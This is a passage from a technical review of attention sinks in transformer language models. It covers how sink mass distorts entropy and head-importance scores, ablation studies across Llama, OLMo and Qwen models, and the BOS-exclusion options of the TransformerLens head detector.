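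For some uses, the cause of low entropy does not matter. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to decide how much computation each head gets when a model reads a long text, with the minimum going to heads whose entropy stays below 0.00001. At that level, a single position has more than 99.999 per cent of the weight, so a head can skip nearly all the others whether that position is a sink or a relevant word. Xu and colleagues do not exclude sinks. They found that the same head can fall below the threshold on one input and above it on another, so a label from one set of texts may not apply to another set. However, their figures come from a compressed version of the attention matrix and may not match the entropy of the full weights.

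*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tests both readings, with one rule that picks the layer with the highest entropy and another that picks the lowest. It justifies the second rule by saying that low entropy may reflect reliance on specific evidence. Both rules average attention across all heads before calculating entropy, and neither formula leaves out the first token.

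Studies of image models sometimes use measures that are less affected by sinks. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) rescales attention over the image patches before calculating entropy, which removes sinks on special tokens but not sinks on patches. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports both the average entropy of individual heads and the entropy of their averaged attention. In its model, the average entropy of individual heads is lower than in the original, but the entropy of their averaged attention remains high. The paper presents this as evidence that different heads specialise in different parts of the image. A single sink shared by all the heads would have lowered both measures.

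### Following entropy during training

A head can look more selective when only its sink has grown. If the sink mass rises from 0.1 to 0.7 while the entropy of the remaining weights stays at 2.6, total entropy falls from 2.67 to 1.39, although the head divides its attention among the other tokens exactly as before.

Chen and colleagues found that entropy generally fell as they trained a 573-million-parameter Llama-style model. The variation in entropy between heads rose quickly and then declined in deep layers, but rose steadily in shallow layers. They interpret this variation as a measure of how much the heads differ in function, and conclude that deep layers mature first. But the deep-layer pattern could also arise if a few heads formed sinks early and most of the others followed. Their entropy measurements cannot distinguish these explanations because they include the first token.

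Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use a related measure to predict whether a model's answer is correct. They calculate how sensitive a query's attention weights are to changes in its match scores, which depends only on the sum of the squared weights:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2 = 1 - s^2 - (1-s)^2 \sum_j p_j^2$$

They interpret low sensitivity as a sign that training has settled the head's attention pattern. In five checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, sensitivity fell by a pooled 0.0035 on questions the model had just learned to answer. In a head that has a sink mass of 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over ten tokens, an increase in sink mass of less than 0.003 would produce the same drop.

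A head with a sink mass of 0.9 has a sensitivity below 0.19, however it divides the remaining attention. Such a head is stable in this sense, but this does not show that it has learned anything about the question. Ostmeier and colleagues exclude padding tokens but not the first token. The measure still predicts correctness fairly well, with an average score of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sink affects how this result should be explained more than how useful the measure is in practice.

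The same is true of *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses entropy to sort the tokens a model generates during reinforcement learning. It calls the 20 per cent with the lowest entropy "anchors" and the 20 per cent with the highest "explorers". Training only on anchors was stable, while five of eight runs on explorers alone collapsed. Emphasising low-entropy tokens early in training and high-entropy tokens later raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks from 34.39 to 37.40.

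Li and colleagues argue that anchors depend on a few relevant positions. As evidence, they show that anchors need fewer positions than explorers to reach a given share of the attention. But a large weight on the first token would produce the same result. Their default measure includes that token and averages over all the heads in a layer, so some anchors may be tokens at which many heads attend mostly to the first token.

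### Reporting two numbers

Reporting the sink mass $s$ and the entropy of the remaining weights separately avoids most of these ambiguities. The three heads in the first table, whose total entropies are nearly equal, would have clearly different pairs of values. For the sink mass, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a BOS sink score for each head. It also found that in deeper layers, ablating heads with higher sink scores tended to have less effect.

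Entropy without the first token becomes unreliable when the other tokens have almost no weight. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.999, the entropy of the rest is 3.91 nats if the remaining weight is spread evenly over 50 tokens and zero if it is all on one. Total entropy differs by only 0.004 nats between the two cases, and the head's output will usually be almost the same. Researchers can leave out queries whose remaining weight is below a minimum, such as 0.05, and report how many they left out.

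They can also weight each query by the attention it has left:

$$\bar H_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-s_i)\,H_{\text{rest},i}}{\sum_i (1-s_i)}$$

With this average, the second part of the identity holds exactly for a whole set of queries, and only $h(s)$ has to be averaged separately. *Contribution Weights* does not report the weighted average, and its average of 2.61 for Llama 8B counts a nearly idle query as much as a fully active one. If the published entropies and first-token weights come from the same queries, they put the weighted average between about 2.1 and 4.1. Attention to the ordinary tokens that shape the output could therefore be more or less concentrated than 2.61 suggests.

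## Heads that do nothing: one Llama 2 head and ablation tests across models

Some attention heads put most of their attention on the first token in one kind of text but do useful work in another. A score computed on only one kind of text can therefore make a head look idle when it is active elsewhere. Researchers check for this by ablation, replacing the head's output with zero or an average and measuring how much worse the model performs.

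### A head that works on code and rests on prose

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, tested head 25 in layer 16 (counting from zero) of Llama 2 7B on samples from two parts of RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The head attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia articles, but to other tokens on code from GitHub.

They then set the head's value vectors to zero, so that it output nothing, and measured the change in prediction loss. The loss rose markedly on the code but hardly changed on the Wikipedia articles. Both the attention pattern and the ablation therefore indicate that this head is dormant on prose and active on code.

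Guo and colleagues call a head active on a token if it adds substantially to the running vector there, and dormant if it adds very little. They first saw a head switch between the two in a one-layer, one-head model they trained on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current character, but after three triggers ("t", "e" and a space), it repeats the character before the trigger. The trained head attends to the previous position at the triggers and to BOS everywhere else. When they zeroed the head's output, the model predicted the repeated characters worse than random guessing, but predicted the others as well as before.

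We know exactly what the head in the small model does, but the Llama 2 experiment shows only when the head is active, not what it computes on code. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads depend on context in a similar way, and they chose this one because its conditions are easy to describe. Other heads may become active under conditions that don't match an obvious type of text, which would make them harder to detect.

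An ablation test does not prevent this mistake if it is run on the same text used to compute the score. Suppose a head has a sink mass of 0.95 on prose and 0.3 on code, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.02 on code and not at all on prose. In a sample that is 95 per cent prose, its average sink mass is 0.92 and the average rise in loss is only 0.001. The head would count as a sink head even at the strict threshold of 0.8, and the ablation would seem to confirm that it does nothing.

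### Twelve scores for finding idle heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested more broadly whether heavy attention to the first token means that a head is inactive. They used 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their twelve scores come from six measurements:

| Measurement | Sign of an inactive head |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | High |
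| Average attention entropy | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of all value vectors | Short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Short |
| Average length of the head's output | Short |

Each measurement gives one raw score and one relative score, which divides it by the average for the heads in the same layer. The relative version matters because typical lengths differ greatly between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1.0 may be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last. If $y_i^{(h)}$ is the output of head $h$ at position $i$, the relative output length for a text of $T$ tokens and a layer of $H$ heads is

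$$r_h = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \lVert y_i^{(h)} \rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \lVert y_i^{(g)} \rVert}$$

For every question in MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues calculated the scores, zeroed the heads that passed a threshold and recorded the model's answer. The set of zeroed heads changes from question to question, so a head that is dormant on only some inputs can be zeroed on just those. They tried seven thresholds per score, up to one that selects about 30 per cent of the heads. For each score, they found the largest percentage of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The table gives this percentage for six of the models and the average for all 14.

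| Model | First-token weight | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6 | 12.2 |

Relative output length ranked first in eight models and among the top three in 13. First-token weight removed slightly more heads than any other score in three models, but far fewer in most of the rest.

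The averages exaggerate the difference, because the second column takes the best of eleven scores for each model while the first uses the same score throughout. But this does not explain the whole gap. The published results for relative output length cover nine models. Even if that score had identified no removable heads in the other five, its average over all 14 would be 8.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure for first-token weight.

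The models are also not independent. Four are versions of OLMo 2 7B at different stages of fine-tuning, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of any score. These four account for 58 per cent of the total difference between the two columns. Without them, the averages are 5.9 and 10.3 per cent.

First-token weight probably does badly in OLMo 2 because it misses the second sink that those models often use. None of the twelve scores adds up the attention on all sinks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that attention weights are a misleading sign of inactivity, but their comparison is mainly evidence against using the weight on one position. A score that first located every sink might do considerably better.

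### Why the first-token threshold moves

The threshold for first-token weight also depends heavily on the benchmark. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues calculated the threshold that would mark 15 per cent of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct as inactive on each of three benchmarks, including PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, and WinoGrande, which tests which noun a sentence refers back to.

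| Benchmark | First-token weight above | Relative output length below |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |
| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |

The first threshold varies by a factor of more than three, whereas the second hardly changes. The location of the heads selected by first-token weight also varies. This measure marks more than 60 per cent of the heads in layer 23 as inactive on MMLU, and more than half of those in layer 3 on PIQA. Relative output length selects similar shares of each layer on all three benchmarks.

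Prompt length explains part of this. The MMLU prompts include five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, whereas the PIQA prompts include none. The first token gets a higher average weight in a short text even from a head that has no sink. If every query spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far, the average weight on the first token is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

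which is 0.13 for 30 tokens and 0.003 for 3,000. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues observed the same trend when they fed three web texts to OLMo 2 7B Instruct at increasing lengths. The number of heads above a fixed first-token threshold fell as the texts grew.

A threshold of 0.077 is also far below the usual 0.3 for a sink head. A head that just exceeds it gives more than 90 per cent of its attention to positions other than the first. The MMLU experiment in OLMo 2 therefore removed many heads that wouldn't normally count as sink heads, so it provides little evidence about whether sink heads are idle.

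The share of removable heads also depends on the benchmark. On PIQA, it averaged 10.0 per cent using first-token weight and 21.4 per cent using the best other score. On WinoGrande, the averages were 6.9 and 14.5 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the share using first-token weight was 1 per cent on MMLU, 12 per cent on WinoGrande and 31 per cent on PIQA. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each figure depends on where a seven-point accuracy curve crosses a 1 per cent line. But a model may also need fewer heads for a short question about everyday objects than for a long prompt about law or medicine.

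### What a short output means

Output length has a clear advantage over attention weight. If the only sink has a value vector of zero and $u$ is the weighted average of the other value vectors, the output has length

$$\lVert o \rVert = (1-s)\,\lVert u \rVert$$

First-token weight measures only the first factor. Fu and colleagues make a similar simplification when they use the average of $1-s$ as a head's importance. Two heads with the same sink mass can write very different amounts if one reads longer value vectors, or if the vectors one head reads partly cancel. Output length reflects both factors and can be measured without knowing where the sinks are. The heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified as inactive by relative output length include one with a sink on the first token, one with a sink on the second and one with two sinks.

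The two kinds of score select mostly different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set every threshold to select about a tenth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. For each score that does not use first-token weight, fewer than 19 per cent of the selected heads were also in the top tenth for first-token weight, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Heads with short outputs may still have strong sinks, because the first token receives most of the attention in this model and many heads outside the top tenth also attend to it heavily.

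A head with a short output can be removable without being a no-op. The 15 per cent of heads selected in OLMo 2 7B Instruct include some whose outputs are more than 40 per cent as long as their layer's average. Yet the model lost less than 1 per cent of its MMLU accuracy when the outputs of 19.5 per cent of its heads were set to zero. Some of the removable heads were therefore producing a fair amount of output that the model did not need to answer the questions.

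Averaging over a text can also hide rare but important activity. A head that writes a vector of length 10 at one token in 100 and nothing elsewhere has an average output length of 0.1, so it looks inactive if the layer's average is 1. The head in Gemma 7B that acts after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS could look inactive for this reason on text with few apostrophes. Measuring the output only at the last token avoids this problem for multiple-choice tests, where the model answers at that position, but it ignores what the head contributed to earlier positions.

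Where the length is measured matters less. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure a head's output before the output matrix, which could stretch or shrink it. When they repeated the test after that matrix in three models, the average share of removable heads was 8.3 per cent instead of 8.6. Scoring heads by first-token weight in the same models gave an average of 2.6 per cent. Comparing first-token weight with this one length score is also fairer than comparing it with the best of eleven scores.

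One practical drawback of relative output length is that a program must compute a head's output before it can decide to skip the head. Attention weights are available earlier. A researcher who wants to remove heads permanently can measure them once on a sample.

### Removing the heads that attend most to BOS

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tests permanent removal of heads. It first ablates single heads in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and compares the effect on MMLU accuracy with each head's BOS sink score, its average attention weight on BOS. Ablating a high-scoring head left accuracy close to the original in all three models. Ablating low-scoring heads had more varied effects and occasionally caused a clear drop. The drops were largest in Gemma, perhaps because it has only 272 heads, while the other two models have more than 1,000 each.

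The early layers fit this pattern less well. Some early heads in Llama 3.1 8B have high scores, and accuracy occasionally fell when the researchers ablated heads there. In the early layers of the other two models, ablating heads with low scores also had little effect. A high score is therefore a fairly good sign that a model can do without a head in its later layers, but a low score does not show that the model needs a head.

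Ablating one head at a time is a weak test of whether a head matters, because a model with 1,000 heads can lose almost any one of them without much effect, and other heads may take over its function, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The paper therefore also removes many heads at once. It ranks the heads by BOS sink score on MMLU questions and zeroes the highest-scoring ones for every input, leaving the first and last layers intact. The table shows the results of removing 12.5 per cent of the heads. The multiple-choice figure is the average accuracy on eight benchmarks, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing.

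| Model | Multiple choice, per cent | GSM8K, per cent | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 7.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

Multiple-choice accuracy fell by less than one point in every model, but Qwen3 4B lost nearly two thirds of its score on GSM8K. The multiple-choice results alone are therefore not enough to show that the removed heads do nothing. Some may be dormant on multiple-choice questions but active when the model works through a problem, just as the Llama 2 head is active only on code. Or the heads may contribute a little to every token, so that removing them causes small errors that accumulate over a long written answer. The benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only single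 passes through a model, so their figure of 12.2 per cent may not hold for written answers either.

The two studies agree well where they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 8.6 per cent of heads, chosen by first-token weight, before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1 per cent. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed 12.5 per cent of heads, and accuracy fell from 65.3 to 63.4 per cent. When it removed 25 per cent, accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent. The agreement is reassuring because one study chose the heads afresh for every question and the other removed the same heads throughout.

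Choosing which heads to remove by BOS sink score also preserved multiple-choice accuracy better than two standard pruning methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of these, Wanda-SP, which ranks components by the size of their weights and inputs, lowered the multiple-choice average to 64.7 per cent. However, it raised perplexity only to 8.5, while the BOS method raised it to 11.2. Heads that attend strongly to BOS therefore seem to matter more for predicting ordinary text than for choosing among answers.

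### Whether the sink's value vector is inert

Ablating a head removes everything it writes. A narrower test removes only the sink's contribution by changing its value vector and leaving the attention weights alone. If the sink is a pure no-op, this should make no difference.

When Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in every head of Qwen3 8B, scores fell by 6 points on average, although they described the loss from this ablation as negligible. The loss varied widely across benchmarks. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible continuation, fell from 75.0 to 61.0 per cent, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 87.6 per cent. The average loss was much smaller in Qwen3 14B, but it includes a drop of 4.4 points on MMLU and a gain of 4.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

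*Contribution Weights* reaches the opposite conclusion in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. It multiplies the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30, where the model has sinks, and measures perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell, and the paper concludes that the sink actively suppresses information from other tokens.

Its explanation depends on the direction of the value vectors. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine is about −0.2 between the first token's value vector and those of other tokens, and about 0.2 between the value vectors of two other tokens. The first token's value vector therefore points slightly against the direction the others share.

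This affects how output length depends on sink mass. Let $v$ be the sink's value vector and $u$ the weighted average of the others, both measured after the output matrix. The head's output is $sv + (1-s)u$, so

$$\lVert o \rVert^2 = s^2 \lVert v \rVert^2 + 2s(1-s)\, v \cdot u + (1-s)^2 \lVert u \rVert^2$$

If $u$ stays the same as $s$ changes, the output is shortest at

$$s^* = \frac{\lVert u \rVert^2 - v \cdot u}{\lVert u - v \rVert^2}$$

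When $v \cdot u$ is negative, $s^*$ is always below 1, so a head that moves its last bit of attention to the sink writes a longer output vector. *Contribution Weights* finds in practice that outputs are shortest at sink masses clearly below 1. It treats $\lVert u \rVert$ and $v \cdot u$ as constant within each head, and in most layers the median fit behind this assumption explains more than 70 per cent of the variation.

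The minimum can be below 1 even when the sink does not oppose the other tokens. If $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, then $v \cdot u$ is zero and $s^*$ is still below 1 for any nonzero value vector. The negative cosine only moves the minimum further down.

An example with the reported angles shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1, the sink's has length 0.2, and the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many tokens. The average $u$ then has a length of only about 0.45, because the vectors it combines point in different directions. (The main text of *Contribution Weights* describes this quantity as the average length of the vectors, but the derivation needs the length of their average.)

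| Sink mass | Output length | Output length with the sink's value set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The output is shortest at a sink mass of 0.75. If the head gave all its remaining attention to one token, the minimum would be at 0.93. In both cases, most of the shortening comes from the other tokens losing attention, an effect the last column shows on its own. The direction of the sink's value vector shortens the output further only while the sink mass is below two thirds. Above that, a value vector of zero would make the output shorter. With average angles like these, the sink's opposing direction accounts for a small part of the shortening, though it may account for more in particular heads.

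Many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens add up along the direction those tokens share, and *Contribution Weights* suggests that the sink's opposition serves to cancel some of this drift. The paper plots one head's outputs with and without the sink's value vector. All the short outputs point in the same general direction as ordinary value vectors when the sink's vector is left out, but they are perpendicular to that direction or slightly opposed to it when the vector is included.

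The perplexity test is also consistent with a simpler explanation. BOS has the same value vector in every text, so a head with a nearly constant sink mass adds nearly the same vector at every position. Later layers may have come to depend on this constant, so removing it would raise perplexity even if it cancelled nothing. Zeroing the sink's value and adding back its average contribution would separate the two explanations. If perplexity recovered, the constant alone would be enough.

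### How far the results conflict

The two studies of the value vector differ in almost every respect:

| | Fu and colleagues | *Contribution Weights* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 8B and 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Where they changed the value | Every head, or only heads with a first-token weight above 0.75 | Layers 2 to 30 |
| Change | Set to zero | Scaled down gradually to zero |
| Measure | Accuracy on nine benchmarks | Perplexity on web text |
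| Result | Average loss of 6 points (8B) or 1 point (14B) in every head, none in strong-sink heads | Steady rise in perplexity |

Both studies find harm when they change the value vector across a model. The six-point loss in Qwen3 8B, which Fu and colleagues call negligible, supports the conclusion that the sink's value matters. Their other test, on strong-sink heads alone, has no counterpart in the Llama experiment. The harm in the Llama experiment may come mostly from heads with moderate sinks, whose value vectors are less likely to be close to zero.

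Perplexity can also be more sensitive than benchmark scores. When *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed an eighth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose by 46 per cent while the multiple-choice average fell by 0.4 points. Zeroing the sink's value in strong-sink heads could likewise raise perplexity without changing benchmark scores. Fu and colleagues also made their change after the model had stored its keys and values. If the model had already processed the prompt by then, the change would have affected only the tokens generated afterwards, which might be why GSM8K scores hardly changed.

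Showing that a head can be ablated without harm doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a head has a sink mass of 0.9 and the sink's value vector is $-u/9$. The two parts of the output cancel, since $0.9 \times (-u/9) + 0.1\,u = 0$. Zeroing the whole head then changes nothing, but zeroing only the sink's value leaves an output of $0.1\,u$ that wasn't there before. A model may therefore work without a head but still depend on the sink's value vector while that head is in place. In real heads with a cosine of −0.2, the two parts would cancel only partly.

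Experiments on image models suggest another way both results could be right. Fesser and colleagues changed sink values in trained models and measured the effect on the final vectors for each part of the image. Some sinks had very short value vectors. Zeroing these values or swapping in another sink's value made little difference, but replacing them with an ordinary value disrupted the final vectors. Other sinks passed shared content to many positions, and removing their contribution was also disruptive. Both kinds occur in the same model and look alike in an attention map. If language models also contain both, zeroing every sink value would damage the second kind, while zeroing only the shortest ones would do little harm.

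The measurements are therefore compatible, although the two papers describe the sink in opposite terms. The first token's value vector matters across a whole model, but it seems unnecessary in heads that attend very strongly to that token, at least on benchmarks. Repeating the Llama perplexity test in those heads alone would show whether this is also true on ordinary text.

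## Leaving the first position out: the TransformerLens head detector

The simplest way to correct a head score for sinks is to leave out the first position and rescale the remaining weights. The TransformerLens library offers this as an option in its head detector, which scores heads for induction and two simpler patterns. The option gives sensible results for a head that is often active, but it can give a high score to a head that does almost nothing.

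### How the detector scores a head

The detector compares a head's attention weights with a target pattern $D$. An entry $D_{ij}$ is 1 if a head of the chosen type should attend from position $i$ to position $j$, and 0 otherwise. For induction heads, the 1s are at the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current token. The documentation page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, gives the default measure, "mul", as the attention on these positions divided by all the attention:

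$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}}$$

Each query's weights sum to 1, so the denominator is the number of queries, and the default score is an average over all queries, including those with nothing to match. If a token has occurred several times, the pattern marks the position after each occurrence, so dividing attention among those positions doesn't lower a head's score.

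The option to exclude BOS is off by default. When it is on, the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) sets every weight on the first position to zero before computing the score's numerator and denominator. The induction pattern never has a target in the first position, so only the denominator of an induction score shrinks. For duplicate-token heads, the option can also remove false matches with a sink, which shrinks the numerator too. The code excludes the first position whatever token is there, so in a text without BOS it excludes an ordinary word. A second option excludes attention from each token to itself, which some heads use as a sink instead.

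Take the induction head from the earlier example, which gives BOS a weight of 0.92 when nothing matches. When there is a match, it gives the target 0.71 and BOS 0.26. On 50 queries of each kind, its scores are

$$\text{with BOS: } \frac{50 \times 0.71}{100} \approx 0.36 \qquad \text{without BOS: } \frac{50 \times 0.71}{50 \times 0.08 + 50 \times 0.74} = \frac{35.5}{41} \approx 0.87$$

This leaves out BOS's own query, which would lower the first score to 0.35 and not affect the second.

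### Pooling the queries or averaging them

The detector adds up the weights of all queries before it divides. If $s_i$ is the weight that query $i$ gives the first position and $p_i$ is the targets' share of the rest, the score without BOS is

$$\frac{\sum_i (1-s_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-s_i)}$$

Each query counts in proportion to the attention it has left. In the example, half the queries have no match, but they contribute only 4 of the 41 units in the denominator. Rescaling each query separately and then averaging gives a very different result, 0.48, because the ratio is about 0.96 for each query with a match and zero for each of the others. Averaging over only the matched queries gives 0.96.

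The pooled score measures how much of the head's attention to ordinary tokens goes to targets, so it also depends on how much attention the head gives BOS when there is nothing to match. If BOS received 0.5 instead of 0.92 on the unmatched queries, the pooled score would fall from 0.87 to 0.57, even though attention on the matched queries would not change.

The pooled score is also a poor measure of how many matches the head finds. A head that attends to the target on one of the 50 matched queries, and gives BOS all its attention on every other query, scores a perfect 1. Averaging over matched queries and reporting the sink mass on them is a better way to test whether a head recognises matches. The pooled score is more useful for showing what a head mostly does when it is active.

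### The "abs" measure

The detector's other measure, "abs", starts from the differences between the weights and the pattern. For $T$ queries, it is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,j} \lvert a_{ij} - D_{ij} \rvert$$

If the pattern marks at most one target for a query, the differences for that query add up to between 0 and 2, so the score runs from −1 to 1. TransformerLens recommends "mul" for exploration and "abs" for testing precise predictions. For example, if a researcher predicts that a head gives 0.2 of its attention to one position and 0.8 to another, only "abs" can distinguish this from an equal split.

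Excluding BOS has a different effect here because the code sets the differences in the first column to zero but does not rescale anything. A head then loses no points for the attention on BOS itself, but it still loses points for any attention that the target does not receive.

The table compares three heads on 50 queries with a match and 50 without. The perfect head puts all its attention on the target when there is a match and on BOS when there isn't. The nearly idle head puts 0.995 of its attention on BOS, 0.004 on the target and 0.001 on other tokens when there is a match, and all of it on BOS when there isn't.

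| Head | "Mul" with BOS | "Mul" without BOS | "Abs" with BOS | "Abs" without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect head | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Head from the example | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Nearly idle head | 0.002 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

### A high score for a head that writes almost nothing

The nearly idle head scores 0.80 because the target receives 0.004 of the 0.005 attention weight left when BOS is excluded. The working head scores only slightly higher, at 0.87, although it gives the target almost 180 times as much weight. If BOS has a value vector close to zero, the nearly idle head writes almost nothing even when it attends to a match.

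"Abs" gives the nearly idle head a lower score, but still gives it credit for attending to BOS. A head that gave BOS all its attention on every query would also score 0.50, because it would match the pattern perfectly on the half of the queries that have no target. If only one query in ten had a target, as might happen in ordinary text, the same head would score 0.90. For this head, "mul" would divide zero by zero and return no usable score.

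Reporting the sink mass on matched queries or the length of the head's output next to the score would expose the problem. Another remedy is to require a minimum non-sink weight. For the pooled score, this minimum should apply to the head's average over matched queries, because a query with little non-sink weight already counts for little, and the nearly idle head scores well only because all its queries are like this. A minimum of 0.05 would exclude the nearly idle head, which has a non-sink weight of 0.005, and keep the working head, which has 0.74.

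If each query is rescaled separately, each one needs to meet the minimum, because a query with 0.005 of its attention left would otherwise count as much as one with 0.74. A per-query minimum can also change the pooled score. In the example, a minimum of 0.1 would drop the unmatched queries and raise the working head's score from 0.87 to 0.96, so researchers should report the minimum they use.

In the April 2026 version of the code, if a user gives the detector a list of texts and one of its built-in patterns, it scores each text separately without passing on the user's options. The average then includes BOS even if the user chose to exclude it, so the head in the example would score 0.36 instead of 0.87 without any warning.

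The second pitfall is that, with "mul", excluding BOS overwrites the saved attention weights on the first position with zeros. If those weights are reused, the sink mass comes out as zero and later scores leave out BOS even with the option off, so the sink mass should be measured first. The detector may also change soon, since it is written for an older way of loading models that Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, plans to remove in the next major version.

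### Deciding which positions are sinks

Excluding only the first position is easy, but it leaves any other sinks in the denominator. Suppose a head gives two sinks 0.4 and 0.3 of its attention, the target 0.27 and other tokens 0.03. Excluding the first sink raises the head's score from 0.27 to 0.45, and excluding both raises it to 0.90. *Contribution Weights* reports that Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B have several sinks, so this error could be common in those models.

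A high weight on the first position also does not prove that the position is a sink, especially in a short text. mlxterp's *Tutorial 5*, a guide to another interpretability tool, runs Llama 3.2 1B on a nine-word sentence and labels every head that scores above 0.3 for the first token. 510 of the model's 512 heads meet this threshold. But in a ten-token text, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average weight of 0.29. The same tutorial finds 14 induction heads using repeated random tokens, and at least 12 of them must be among the 510.

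*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* uses a much broader rule. In a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B, it classified the attention from 102,400 queries in 2,048-token passages from four novels. It treated BOS, the first 64 positions, all newlines and any key with more than 5 per cent of the attention in a passage as sinks, and counted their weight only as "abstention".

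These sinks received 60 per cent of all attention. Their share was 84 per cent in layer 2 and 35 to 39 per cent in layers 0 and 13. The choice of denominator therefore matters a great deal. Classic single-token induction accounts for 1.7 per cent of non-sink attention, but only about 0.7 per cent of the total.

Few heads put nearly all their attention on sinks most of the time. In the census, a head abstains on a query when at least 90 per cent of its weight is on sinks. The median head abstains on only 3.8 per cent of queries, and a quarter of heads abstain on at least 22.6 per cent. Much of the sink mass must therefore come from queries whose attention is split between sinks and other tokens. A sink-excluded score is fairly informative for these queries because the other tokens still have substantial weight.

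Most heads are still not easy to label after sinks are excluded. The census sorts the remaining attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, and the median head's most common operation accounts for only 23 per cent of it. Of the 13 heads that most consistently help to predict the next word by reading distant text, one has 51 per cent of its attention on induction targets and ten have less than 10 per cent. A head with a low sink-excluded score on prose may therefore still find matches but do other things as well.

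### What a broad rule removes

The census rule suits long passages of prose but not a standard induction test, in which BOS comes before 50 random tokens and their repetition. Every induction target in that test lies within the first 52 positions, so excluding the first 64 would remove them all. Even in long passages, the rule counts some ordinary attention as sink mass. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first 64 positions about 14 per cent of it, averaged over all 2,048 queries in a passage.

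Excluding every newline is also too broad. In layer 2 of Mistral 7B, the running vector of BOS is 614 times as long as a typical token's, and the first newline's is 712 times as long, but later newlines have ordinary vectors. Some heads attend to newlines as part of their function. The rhyming head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to the line break after a rhyming word and copies it, so excluding newlines would discard its real target.

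The 5 per cent limit is safer in long texts. In the test with 50 repeated tokens, each target has one matching query, which supplies at most about 1 per cent of the attention from all 101 positions. But in a prompt of fewer than 20 tokens, a single query can push a target over the limit by giving it all its attention, and in a prompt of 15 tokens a weight of 0.75 is enough. The rule can also remove real targets from longer texts if many queries attend to the same token, such as an instruction or the name of the main character, though in a passage of 2,048 tokens this would take as much weight as 103 queries can give. The limit must apply to the total over all queries, because a 5 per cent limit on each query's weights would remove nearly every target that a good induction head attends to.

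Even this broad rule probably misses some resting attention. Function words such as articles and commas at least 65 tokens back receive 17.3 per cent of the non-sink attention. The census found that this attention hardly helps to predict the next token, and interprets it as resting too. But it did not ablate these heads, and a head may use function words for something other than predicting the next token.

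### Rules based on similarity or total attention

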